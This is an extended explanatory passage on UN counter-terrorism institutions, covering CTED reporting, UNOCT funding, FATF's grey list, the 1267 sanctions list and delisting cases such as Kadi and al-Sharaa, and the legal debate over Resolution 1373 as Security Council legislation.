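In 2002 anyone could follow Jamaica's progress by reading its letters to the CTC. That is no longer possible for most states. The CTC stopped publishing national reports on Resolution 1373 after 2006. CTED shares its detailed survey only with the state concerned, and a visit report stays confidential unless the government decides otherwise. CTED used to publish global surveys showing where states in general were and were not making progress, but the Council discontinued them in 2021.

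Few states have published the reports on CTED's visits to them. Finland has, and Hungary did so in July 2026, 13 months after its visit, with some passages redacted. Even UN agencies have had trouble getting access to the reports. CTED has put 52 of them on an online platform for the UN bodies that work on terrorism, a quarter of the number of visits it had made by September 2024.

This secrecy undermines a main purpose of the visits, to direct aid to the right places. Fink writes that CTED sometimes finalises a report long after the visit, if at all, and that delays and politics make the reports less useful to the people who design aid projects. The CTC has partly addressed this through the 2021 procedures, under which it shares the needs identified in its surveys with UN partners unless the government objects within 60 days. An aid agency can therefore learn that a country needs help with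 border screening, but it may not see the analysis behind that judgement.

It is also hard to tell whether governments act on the recommendations. In December 2021 the Council asked CTED to review its own work, including the "effectiveness, timeliness and impact" of its visits and recommendations. Fink reports that nearly four years later, neither the public nor the wider UN membership had seen the review. The Council renewed CTED's mandate anyway in December 2025, extending it until January 2029 (Security Council Report, 2025). The best evidence of impact comes from states such as Switzerland, the Philippines and the Maldives, which have volunteered accounts of what they did after a visit. Those accounts are useful but flattering, since each government chooses which of the many recommendations it received to mention.

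### Who delivers the help, and who pays for it

CTED identifies what help a state needs, but neither it nor the CTC provides that help. The CTC says the two bodies link states' needs with projects that other bodies run. UNODC helps governments draft terrorism laws and advises them on criminal justice. UNOCT, which the General Assembly created in 2017, runs training and advisory projects under the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. Donor governments also help states directly.

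CTED can link its assessments to assistance by bringing organizations that provide help on its country visits. When it returned to Togo in March 2026, its delegation included experts from UNODC, the UN Development Programme, the International Organization for Migration, Interpol and West Africa's anti-money-laundering body (Counter-Terrorism Committee, 2026). They could hear about the gaps first-hand without waiting for the report.

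UNOCT is much larger than CTED. Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Incremental Reform*, an independent review from the Global Center on Cooperative Security, put its staff at about 200 in September 2025, nearly half of them outside New York. Most of its money is voluntary. According to UNOCT, its trust fund had raised $433.0 million by the end of November 2025, counting from the fund's creation in 2009. The largest contributors were:

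| Contributor | Total, 2009 to November 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $141.2 million | 33% |
| Saudi Arabia | $110.7 million | 26% |
| European Union | $41.6 million | 10% |
| Germany | $18.0 million | 4% |
| All others | $121.5 million | 28% |

Two Gulf monarchies have thus supplied 58% of the fund. The United States has given $13.4 million, or about 3%.

The fund once depended more on those two states. By March 2021 it had received $335.6 million, including $137.8 million from Qatar and $110 million from Saudi Arabia, according to the Global Center on Cooperative Security (2022). Together the two states had given 74% of the total. Between then and November 2025 the fund's total grew by about $97 million, but the two states' totals grew by only about $4 million. The 2021 figures may have included money promised for later years, so the small increase doesn't show that Qatar and Saudi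 Arabia had stopped paying. Qatar has renewed its annual support until the end of 2026, according to the Qatar Tribune's *Qatar affirms commitment to continue supporting UN counter-terrorism efforts*.

In 2021 Qatar's contribution was the main funding for UNOCT's leadership, policy and coordination, work that an international office would normally pay for from its core budget. The share of UNOCT's annual budget covered by the UN's regular budget, to which all members must contribute, rose from 3% in 2022 to 20% in 2024. But the UN then ran short of cash, and UNOCT's funding from the regular budget for 2026 fell by 15.5%, to about $10.2 million.

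Critics believe that the donors have shaped the work. *New study on UN's counterterrorism architecture*, published by the German political foundation FES, blames "undemocratic states with deep pockets" for a preference for security programmes over prevention and human rights. The contribution figures cannot prove that. There is better evidence that reliance on earmarked donations gives UNOCT a strong incentive to run projects. Interviewees repeatedly told Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues that UNOCT put short-term, donor-funded projects ahead of coordinating the rest of the UN.

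The UN's own auditors reached a similar view. The *Evaluation of the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism* (2025), by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), covered 2020 to 2024 and found that UNOCT put too much emphasis on delivering training and advice itself. All five of its substantive offices were doing so, including the human rights section. The evaluation also found that UNOCT had strengthened capacities in the five countries studied: Iraq, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Officials there appreciated the help, other UN bodies doubted its effectiveness, and the evaluation found that the lasting effects were mixed. Both the officials and the other UN bodies had a stake in the matter, since the officials received free training and the other bodies compete with UNOCT for funds.

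One example of such aid is the EU-UN Global Terrorism Threats Facility, which the European Union funds and UNOCT and UNODC have run together since 2022, in consultation with CTED. A government with a particular problem can get training and advice designed for it, which is faster than waiting for a global programme to reach the country. According to UNOCT's *Evaluation Reports* page, the main finding of an independent evaluation covering the period to December 2024 was "tangible improvements" in technical skills and institutional processes. This means officials are better equipped, but it doesn't show that they have caught more terrorists or prevented an attack, which would be very hard to measure over two or three years.

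### FATF's grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot bind any state, but governments often fear it more than the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC). The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and publishes 40 recommendations. Recommendation 5 asks states to criminalise terrorist financing, and Recommendation 6 asks them to freeze terrorists' assets under the 1267 list and Resolution 1373. A state that ignores the Council's orders on terrorist financing will therefore do badly when FATF evaluates it.

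Those evaluations are peer reviews. Experts from other governments study a country's laws and visit the country. They grade its laws on each of the 40 recommendations, and they grade how well its system works in practice on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute people who finance terrorism. Regional bodies use the same method, so the reviews cover more than 200 countries and territories. FATF publishes the grades, so anyone can compare countries.

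A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. FATF updates the list three times a year. It also keeps a shorter black list, which has long included Iran and North Korea, and asks its members to take countermeasures against some of the countries on it.

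Banks can face heavy fines at home for handling terrorist or criminal money, so they look harder at customers and payments from countries on FATF's grey list and sometimes turn the business away, although FATF does not tell them to. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries on the list often have other economic problems, so the effect is hard to isolate and the true figure could be quite different. Even a much smaller loss would put more pressure on a government than a meeting with a CTC vice-chair.

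Pakistan's case shows how the pressure works. The country left FATF's grey list in 2015, but in February 2018 the United States, with British, French and German support, proposed listing it again. FATF relisted it that June and set out a 27-item plan, which included prosecuting people who financed terrorism and freezing the assets of UN-listed groups.

The government was slow to act. In October 2019 FATF announced that every deadline had passed and that Pakistan had largely dealt with only five of the 27 items. It threatened further action if there was no significant progress by February 2020. Also in 2019, the IMF made progress on the FATF plan part of its loan programme for Pakistan, so the government needed to satisfy FATF to satisfy the IMF as well.

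Pakistan then moved faster. On 12 February 2020, days before FATF's next meeting, a court in Lahore convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing. Saeed founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and he had been on the 1267 list since December 2008. Parliament passed several new laws later that year. By June 2021 only one of the 27 items remained, but FATF added a second plan of seven items, mostly on money laundering. In June 2022 FATF found that Pakistan had substantially completed all 34. Its assessors then visited to check, and in October Pakistan came off FATF's list after more than four years.

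The timing suggests that the list probably changed what Pakistan did, although the IMF loan and American pressure pushed in the same direction. How deep the change went is less clear. FATF could count laws, prosecutions and frozen accounts, but it could not establish whether the security services had abandoned groups they had found useful. Pakistan had also satisfied FATF before, in 2015, and was back on the list three years later.

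FATF also covers only part of Resolution 1373. A country can leave the grey list with weak border controls or a poor record on extradition. FATF's standards also have side effects, particularly for charities. The pressure is greatest on countries that depend on foreign banks and lenders, whatever the size of their terrorism problem. Jamaica was on the list from February 2020 to June 2024. Its action plan included freezing terrorist assets without delay, which the Council had ordered in 2001.

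## How do the terrorism sanctions lists work, and how does a person get off them?

A government needs names before it can freeze terrorist assets without delay. Some come from the Security Council's 1267 list, which is named after the resolution that created it and covers people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The others come from national designations, which each state makes under its own law and on its own evidence because Resolution 1373 does not include a list.

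People often confuse the two systems, partly because banks check their customers against both kinds of list at once. A group without links to Islamic State or Al-Qaida does not belong on the 1267 list, however deadly its attacks, but any state can still designate it nationally. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom both ban the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that carries out attacks in Pakistan. Yet in June 2026 media outlets reported that these two governments and France had blocked a request by China and Pakistan to put the group on the 1267 list, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026). The three reportedly said there was too little evidence linking the group to Islamic State or Al-Qaida.

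A national designation has legal force only within the jurisdiction of the state that makes it. When Jamaica's Supreme Court listed Trevor Forrest in June 2026, its order did not require banks in Canada to do anything. A government can ask another to freeze the assets of someone it has designated. FATF expects the second government to consider the request promptly, but that government decides whether the grounds are good enough. In practice the American list has the most effect abroad, because foreign banks that need access to dollars avoid doing business with people on it.

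### From the Taliban to Islamic State

The 1267 list began as a way to pressure one government. In October 1999 the Council demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. In Resolution 1267 it froze the Taliban's funds, grounded their aircraft and set up a committee of all 15 Council members to run the sanctions. This committee is separate from the CTC, although the same states sit on both.

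The Taliban did not comply. In December 2000, in Resolution 1333, the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and people associated with him, including Al-Qaida, and told the committee to keep a list of them. China and Malaysia abstained. The measures would lapse after a year unless the Council renewed them.

The UN sanctions began as a way to put pressure on the Taliban government, which had lost power by January 2002. The Security Council kept the sanctions but, in Resolution 1390, removed their link to Afghan territory and their expiry date. It applied an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo to listed people and organizations wherever they were, so a businessman in Jeddah or a charity in Stockholm could now be sanctioned.

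In June 2011 the Council split the list in two. The Afghan government and its Western allies wanted to negotiate with members of the Taliban, and having them on the same list as Al-Qaida, as its partners, made that awkward. Resolution 1988 gave the Taliban their own list and committee, and Resolution 1989 kept the original committee for Al-Qaida. The Taliban list is still in force, though the war is over and the movement has governed Afghanistan since August 2021. In April 2026 the committee amended 17 of the list's entries, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Sanctions Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1988 (2011)* (2026). *Afghanistan Regime*, by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, cites a 2026 resolution as the list's current legal basis.

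The last large change came in December 2015, when Resolution 2253 added Islamic State to the regime's name and made association with either Islamic State or Al-Qaida grounds for listing. Islamic State had grown out of Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, which was already on the list, but the two groups had since split and were fighting in Syria. The Council set out the current rules in Resolution 2734 of June 2024.

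### How a name goes on the 1267 list

Any UN member state can propose a name. The state fills in a standard form with identifying details, such as aliases, birth dates and passport numbers, and attaches a statement of case. The statement must explain in detail how the person is associated with Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and it can draw on intelligence, court records, press reports or the person's own statements. "Associated" covers financing, planning or carrying out the group's activities, recruiting for it, supplying it with arms, and otherwise supporting it. The person does not need to have been convicted or even charged.

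The chair then sends the proposal to all 15 members. If nobody objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list. A member that asks for more time can place a hold, which stops the committee from deciding. Members do not have to justify a hold in public. China used holds and objections to keep Masood Azhar, the founder of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, off the list for about three years, and dropped its opposition in May 2019.

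After adding a name to the list, the committee publishes a summary of its reasons. It did not do this in the early years, but the rules required it by August 2010. That month the committee listed the militant group Harakat-ul Jihad Islami, and a UN notice to governments enclosed copies of summaries. The UN Secretariat also informs the countries where the person is believed to live or hold citizenship, and those countries are supposed to tell the person. Interpol issues a special notice to police forces.

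Three measures then apply in every state:

- **Asset freeze:** nobody may deal with the person's money or property, or make any available to them.
- **Travel ban:** states must refuse the person entry and transit, though a state need not turn away its own nationals.
- **Arms embargo:** nobody may supply the person with weapons, military equipment or training.

The freeze has exceptions, including one for humanitarian work. A government can also let a listed person have money for food, rent, medicine and lawyers if it notifies the committee and the committee does not object. Larger or unusual payments need the committee's approval. Governments seldom use these procedures. In the second half of 2025 the committee received five requests for exceptions to the asset freeze. It granted three and refused one.

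### A list that changes slowly

In mid-December 2025 the 1267 list held 252 people and 89 entities (groups, companies and charities). The committee removed one group in February 2026 and added three people in March, the last of them on the 30th (UN Security Council, 2026). It then removed seven people in May and three in October. If it made no other changes, the list held about 245 people and 88 entities by late October.

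Those three additions were more than usual for recent years. In February 2026 France told the Council that the committee had agreed on only one new designation in three years. Denmark, which had chaired the committee in 2025, said a list that did not reflect the current leadership of terrorist groups risked losing its effect. By August 2026, Council members had still not agreed on a chair for that year.

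The newly added names had also been known for some time. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) reports the listing of Sami Jasim al-Jaburi. The United States had designated an Islamic State finance chief of that name in 2015, and Iraq announced his capture in October 2021. An asset freeze can still matter after a capture, because associates may control the money, but it would have mattered more while he was running the group's finances.

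Names also stay on the list long after listing them has stopped being useful. The entries for six of the seven people removed in May 2026 described them as dead or reportedly dead, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). One was Hassan Ghul, an Al-Qaida courier whom the committee listed in March 2012. A drone strike reportedly killed him that October, so he was probably dead for more than 13 of his 14 years on the list. The committee has some reason to want proof of death and some assurance that the frozen money will not go to another listed person, but that hardly explains such a long delay.

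Names are added slowly mainly because the committee works by consensus, so any of its 15 members can block a listing. Politics also limits whom they propose. Pakistan complains that the UN's sanctions single out Muslims and wants the system to cover far-right extremists. The complaint accurately describes the 1267 list, which covers only people and groups linked to one of two jihadist organisations. Extending it to far-right extremists would require a new resolution and probably a definition of terrorism, which the Council has avoided since 2001.

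### Kadi

The same rule made it very hard to leave the list, because any one member could block a removal. A listed person could not apply to the committee directly and had to persuade a government to take up the case. In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, the committee added names quickly, many of them at the request of the United States. Members had about two days to object, and proposing states gave little written explanation.

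Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with investments in Europe, was among those names. The United States designated him on 12 October 2001, and the 1267 committee listed him five days later on suspicion of funding Al-Qaida through a charity and several companies. Two days later, the European Union added him to a regulation that carries out UN sanctions in all its member states. Nobody had charged him with a crime or shown him any evidence. He could not sue the Security Council, so in December 2001 he asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation as it applied to him.

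Kadi lost in September 2005. The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, reasoned that member states had to obey the Security Council and that their duties under the UN Charter prevailed over other treaties. Because the EU regulation copied the UN's list, reviewing it would mean reviewing the Council's decision. The judges concluded they could check that decision only against jus cogens, the small set of rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on torture and slavery. They found no breach, because the freeze was temporary and had exceptions for basic needs, and Kadi could ask his government to approach the sanctions committee.

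The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It reviewed the EU regulation and held that any EU law, including one that carries out a Security Council resolution, must respect the fundamental rights that EU law protects. The court said it was not reviewing the resolution itself, even for compliance with jus cogens, and that striking down the regulation would not challenge the resolution's priority in international law.

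The court held that the EU had violated Kadi's right to be heard by giving him no reasons for the freeze and no chance to respond. Without stated reasons, the courts also had nothing to review. Freezing his property without letting him respond violated his property rights as well. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The distinction between the EU regulation and the Security Council resolution is legally defensible, since the court had power over only the regulation. But if the freeze had lapsed, EU governments would have been in breach of a Security Council order that their own court had declined to review. The lower court's approach avoided that conflict but left Kadi with no judge to review his listing.

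The European Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to comply with the ruling within the three months allowed. It obtained the committee's summary of reasons, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again, and the lower court, by then renamed the General Court, ruled for him in September 2010. The Commission, the United Kingdom and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appealed.

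The 1267 committee removed Kadi on 5 October 2012, while the appeal was still pending, and the EU lifted its own freeze that month. Courts usually drop a case once the disputed measure has been lifted, but the European Court of Justice still decided the appeal on 18 July 2013, and Kadi won. The court held that the EU must give reasons specific enough for a person to answer, and that at least one of them must rest on solid facts. If the person disputes the allegations, the EU has to prove them. It may show secret evidence to the judges alone, but if it withholds that evidence from them too, they must decide the case without it.

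Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but one, about companies in Albania that supposedly sent money to extremists, was too vague. Once he had replied, the EU had no evidence to support any of the allegations, because the committee had given it only the summary. Kadi's case showed that a government that copies the 1267 list often enforces a judgement based on files it has never seen.

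The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled on two similar cases from Switzerland. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the 1267 list, lived in an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. Switzerland generally refused to let him cross it, even after Swiss prosecutors had dropped their investigation of him. The court ruled in 2012 that Switzerland had violated his right to private life because it had not used its discretion to soften the ban. In Al-Dulimi, a 2016 case about sanctions on officials of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the court held that Swiss judges should at least have checked that the UN listing was not arbitrary. In both cases the court interpreted the Council's orders as compatible with human rights, and so avoided deciding which would prevail if they conflicted.

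### The Ombudsperson

The Council responded in stages. In 2006 it created a focal point, an office in the Secretariat that passed listed people's requests to governments but had no say in the outcome. In December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson in Resolution 1904. The judgment was probably the strongest reason, since it showed that Europe might stop enforcing the list, but a group of governments led by Switzerland had been pressing for a review body for years.

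Another case had shown that even the country that proposed a name could struggle to get it removed. In 2003, Belgium proposed listing Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a couple living there. A Belgian investigation later found no grounds for a trial, and Belgium asked the committee to remove them. Other members refused, and the couple stayed under sanctions until the committee removed them in July 2009.

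A petition to the Ombudsperson goes through these steps:

1. The listed person applies directly, without needing a government's support.
2. The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from states and UN experts, with a possible extension of two months.
3. The Ombudsperson spends two more months, again extendable by two, putting the allegations to the petitioner and usually interviewing them.
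4. The Ombudsperson sends the committee a full report with a recommendation.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is well below that of a criminal trial. Because it applies to the present, someone who financed Al-Qaida in 2001 but has since cut all ties can be taken off the list.

At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still needed the agreement of all 15 committee members. In June 2011, Security Council Resolution 1989 let the Ombudsperson recommend an outcome. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it on. A member that objects can ask to refer the question to the Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. In the first decade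 of the new rule, the committee never overrode a recommendation to remove someone, and no member referred one to the Council.

The Council made a similar change for the state that proposed the listing, so the Belgian problem could not recur in the same form. The ways off the list now differ mainly in who can block a removal.

| Route | What happens | Can one committee member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
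| The Ombudsperson recommends removal | The name comes off after 60 days | No, but it can send the question to the Council |
| The Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name | The name stays, unless a member asks for removal | Yes, if a member does ask |
| The state that proposed the listing asks for removal | The name comes off after 60 days | No, but it can send the question to the Council |
| Another state asks for removal | The committee decides by consensus | Yes |
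| The Council votes on a resolution | Needs nine votes and no veto | Only a permanent member, by voting against it |

The Ombudsperson's reports to the Council give running totals. The table takes them from UN (2017), UN (2021) and UN (2024).

| Report | Cases decided | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 73 | 57 | 16 |
| 2021 | 88 | 65 | 23 |
| 2024 | 102 | 71 | 31 |

Petitioners have won 70% of the decided cases, far more than one would expect if the list had been accurate when they applied. Up to August 2017 the committee removed the petitioner in 78% of cases, but between then and the 2024 report it did so in only 14 out of 29, or 48%. The weakest listings, many of them from the hurried months after September 2001, were probably reviewed first, and people listed after those months have had fuller statements of case against them. These rates are weak evidence about the list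 as a whole, because active fighters seldom petition the Ombudsperson.

The Council still has not opened the office to people on the Taliban list or on the UN's lists for North Korea, Libya and other countries. They have to go through the focal point instead. The Council gave the focal point a larger role in 2024, but the committees that run those lists still decide by consensus.

The Ombudsperson is not a court either. States can refuse to share intelligence, and petitioners have no right to see the full report. Removal brings no compensation and no finding that the original listing was wrong. Ombudspersons have complained that the UN employs them as consultants, which fits poorly with the independence the Council promised them. The post was vacant for almost a year after August 2017, and new petitions could not go forward until someone filled it. Even so, people on the 1267 list are much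 better off than Kadi was in 2001.

### The president of Syria

Ahmed al-Sharaa came off the list in a different way. The committee listed him in July 2013 as the leader of the Al-Nusrah Front, Al-Qaida's affiliate in Syria. He later broke with Al-Qaida, and his group became the core of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. A month later he was Syria's interim president but still under a UN travel ban, so the committee had to grant him exemptions to travel, including six in the second half of 2025 alone. He addressed the General Assembly in New York that September.

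The United States wanted him off the list, and the permanent members began discussing it that summer. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the United States circulated a draft resolution on 9 October that would take him off the list and also make exceptions for Syria's reconstruction and for clearing explosives. Members disliked the wording of the exceptions, and some feared it would suggest that Syria itself was under these sanctions. The United States cut the exceptions and produced a much shorter text.

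China's more basic objection concerned the foreign fighters who had helped al-Sharaa win, some of whom had since joined Syria's armed forces. The fighters included members of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uighur group on the 1267 list. China wanted stronger language about the fighters and wanted the removal to last only for a fixed period, after which the Council could review it. Russia supported China's points. The United States added some language on foreign fighters but no time limit.

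The Council adopted Resolution 2799 on 6 November 2025, removing al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the sanctions list. Fourteen members voted in favour and China abstained. According to the UN (2025), China's representative said the sponsor had pushed the text to serve its own interests. Al-Sharaa was due to meet President Trump at the White House four days later. DW reported that Britain lifted its own sanctions on both men the day after the vote.

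In the committee, China could have blocked an ordinary member state's delisting request by objecting. Once the question went to the Council, China would have had to veto the delisting of a sitting president whom every other member wanted to deal with. This may be why Washington chose a resolution, although a resolution was also a more public show of support. The American ambassador called it a "strong political signal".

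The Council removed al-Sharaa for political reasons, namely his new office and its hopes for Syria. The resolution set out what the Council expected of Syria, including action against terrorists and foreign fighters, but neither the Ombudsperson nor any other independent person had weighed the evidence about al-Sharaa's past or present ties. The Council still had good reasons for its decision. Sanctions are meant to change behaviour, and it would have made little sense to freeze the assets of a government's leader while asking him to fight Islamic State. Kadi, by contrast, needed 11 years, two sets of court cases and an Ombudsperson's review to get off the list.

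The committee then removed the Al-Nusrah Front itself on 27 February 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026). In October it removed three men whose entries tied them to the group, one as a fundraiser in Kuwait and two as regional commanders in Syria. The state that had proposed listing them requested their removal, according to a UN press release reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. Keeping people on the list for belonging to the group was hard to justify once the group itself had been removed.

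### Getting off a national list

The Ombudsperson has no authority over national designations, so a person designated by a state has only the remedies that state's law provides. Some states, such as Jamaica, offer review by a judge, while others allow only a request to the ministry that made the decision.

Where courts do have jurisdiction, they have found national designations easier to review than UN listings, because the government itself chose whom to list. In December 2006, the EU court that had rejected Kadi's challenge a year earlier annulled the EU's listing of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. The EU had listed the group under Resolution 1373, and the judges noted that the Security Council had left the choice of names to others. The EU therefore had to give the group reasons and let it respond. The EU listed the group again, lost again in court and removed it in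 January 2009.

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court went further in January 2010. Ministers had implemented Resolution 1373 with an order, made under a 1946 statute, that let them freeze the assets of anyone they reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The court quashed the order because the resolution did not require freezes on suspicion alone and only Parliament could authorise so severe a measure. Parliament passed an emergency law within two weeks to keep the freezes in place, so the people who had won the case gained little at first.

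American courts have been more deferential. In March 2012 a federal judge in Washington upheld the United States' designation of Kadi, relying partly on classified evidence that Kadi could not see. The 1267 committee removed him from its list that October, but the United States kept him on its own list until November 2014.

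## Was the Security Council entitled to legislate for all states?

The courts in Kadi's case and the British asset-freeze case reviewed the laws that governments used to carry out the Council's orders, but they didn't decide whether the Council had the power to order every state to make particular acts crimes. Lawyers have argued about that since 2001. The UN Charter can be read to allow such orders but doesn't clearly authorize them. The best evidence that the Council now has this power, at least for terrorism, is how governments reacted to later resolutions.

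### What counts as legislation

Forcing governments to pass new laws doesn't by itself make a resolution legislative, because ordinary sanctions also force many governments to do so. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon, an international lawyer then at Oxford, looks at the kind of duty the Council imposes. He writes that international legislation lays down general and abstract duties. A particular event may prompt these duties, but they are worded neutrally, cover an unlimited number of cases and usually have no time limit.

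Resolution 1373 fits this description. In Resolution 1390, of January 2002, the Council told states to freeze the money of bin Laden, Al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates. In 1373 it had given the same order, in the same terms, covering the money of anyone who commits a terrorist act.

By 2005, Talmon had counted four legislative resolutions, including 1373 itself. Another was 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In the other two, from 2002 and 2003, the Council asked the International Criminal Court not to investigate peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court. Each request lasted only 12 months, so a definition that requires open-ended duties would exclude these two resolutions.

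### The case against

Matthew Happold, another international lawyer, treats the Charter as a constitution that gives each UN organ its own job. *Taking Stock* (Musmeci, 2023) reports that he describes the Council's role as "essentially reactive". On this view, the Council may respond to a war, or to a government that shelters bombers, and its powers last as long as that situation does. An order against terrorism everywhere does not respond to a particular situation, so the Council would have acted ultra vires (beyond its powers).

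Other critics point to Article 13 of the Charter, which gives the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. The Assembly can only make recommendations on this. At San Francisco in 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly enact binding rules, subject to the Council's approval. If the Council did nothing for 30 days, the rules would take effect anyway, according to *On the Quasi-Legislative Competence of the General Assembly*. The final Charter did not include the proposal. This suggests that the founders did not want a world legislature, but it is weaker evidence of how far they meant the Council's emergency powers to reach.

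The objection about consent is harder to answer. A state can normally avoid a new rule by staying out of a treaty, or by objecting persistently while a custom forms. States also make international law as legal equals. Marschik argues that Council legislation overrides both consent and equality. Talmon replies that every member consented in advance through Article 25 of the UN Charter, and that it makes no sense to demand more democracy for a rule on terrorist financing than for an authorisation of war.

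The comparison with war is good, but the argument from Article 25 is circular. Members agreed to carry out Council decisions made under the Charter, and the dispute is about whether the Charter allows the Council to rewrite their criminal law.

José Alvarez objects to who benefits when the Council legislates. In *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003), he borrows the lawyer Detlev Vagts's term "hegemonic international law" for law that a dominant power shapes to suit itself. He compares the Council with other bodies that make rules for many states, such as the UN's civil aviation agency. Those bodies work in narrower fields, and the aviation agency lets governments opt out. He finds no other body that can override existing treaties and then enforce its rules with sanctions or military force. A hegemon acting through the Council can also blame the legal system for the results, so its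 law "leaves no fingerprints". He cites a December 2001 press report that Washington meant its own report to the CTC, which drew on the new PATRIOT Act, as a template for other countries.

In *The Legitimacy of United Nations Security Council Decisions*, De Wet made the broader complaint that since the Cold War the Council had swung between inaction and overreaction, depending on the short-term interests of the United States and its closest allies.

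The hurried American drafting of Resolution 1373 supports Alvarez, but some governments had their own reasons to vote for it. Ian Johnstone, a professor of international law, interviewed diplomats about the resolution for *Legislation and Adjudication in the UN Security Council* (2008). He reports that some delegations, especially the French, wanted to stop the United States from pushing the UN aside. American influence doesn't make the resolution unlawful, because the Charter doesn't require Council members to vote unselfishly.

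### What Articles 39 and 41 allow

Those who say the Council was entitled to legislate have to show that a general phenomenon can be a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, and that general duties can be "measures" under Article 41.

Defenders of the Council's power to legislate have an easier case to make under Article 39. The article refers to "any threat to the peace", and Rosand points out that the Charter never limits the Council to particular situations. Talmon adds that the UN's task under the Charter is to prevent threats as well as remove them, which would be difficult if the Council always had to wait for a crisis. He also relies on a statement from January 1992, when the Council met at the level of heads of state and government. Its president declared on the members' behalf that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace, and that economic, social, humanitarian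 and ecological instability had become threats too.

However, that statement created no duties. The Council's practice before 2001 supports a broad view of what threatens peace, but gives little support for legislating about such threats.

On Article 41, supporters of Resolution 1373 rely on a 1995 decision in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN's Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal was prosecuting. The tribunal's appeals chamber rejected his argument that the Council had no power to set up the tribunal. It held that the measures listed in Article 41, such as trade embargoes, are only examples, that the article rules out only the use of force, and that the Council has wide discretion in choosing its means. The decision helps supporters of 1373 because a duty to pass a criminal law is no further from a trade embargo than a criminal court is.

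The tribunal's decision doesn't settle whether the Council was entitled to legislate for all states, because the tribunal dealt with one conflict and its judges were ruling on whether their own court lawfully existed. In the same decision, they said that the UN has "no legislature, in the technical sense of the term" (quoted in Galloway, *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*). They also said that the Charter does not place the Council above the law.

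Talmon also defends general measures by arguing that if the Council can order states to freeze the money of everyone behind one terrorist attack, it must be able to order a freeze for everyone who commits such attacks. But this infers a greater power from a lesser one, which does not follow. A police officer's power to close a street after a crash, for example, does not include the power to write the traffic code. Happold disputes that the Council has the greater power.

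Talmon thinks the Council's power to legislate has limits. In his view, it may regulate payments linked to terrorism but not banking in general, and it could not decide how far all states' territorial waters extend. He also argues that it cannot ban a type of weapon for all states, because Article 26 only lets it draw up plans for arms control and submit them to the members. It could still disarm one dangerous state, as it tried to do with Iraq in 1991. Talmon reports that Szasz disagrees and thinks the Council could impose general disarmament duties.

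Together, the two articles are broad enough to cover Resolution 1373 if read generously. They would also have supported a narrower reading in 2001, since the Council had never used them this way before.

### Does urgency help?

Rosand and Szasz both defend the resolution as a practical response to an urgent threat that treaties could not address in time. Szasz cites the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Some of those states, such as India, have always opposed it. A more immediate example was the Terrorist Financing Convention, which had four parties in September 2001. Talmon argues that Council legislation is always emergency legislation. Many governments agreed in 2004, when the Council was debating Resolution 1540. Switzerland, for example, said the Council could take on a legislative role only in exceptional circumstances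 and to meet an urgent need.

An urgent need for an order does not prove that the Council had the authority to give it, and Musmeci notes that Rosand himself defends the Council's role mainly "from a purely pragmatic perspective". The practical record is also mixed: Canada acted within days, but Jamaica passed its law well after the convention had come into force.

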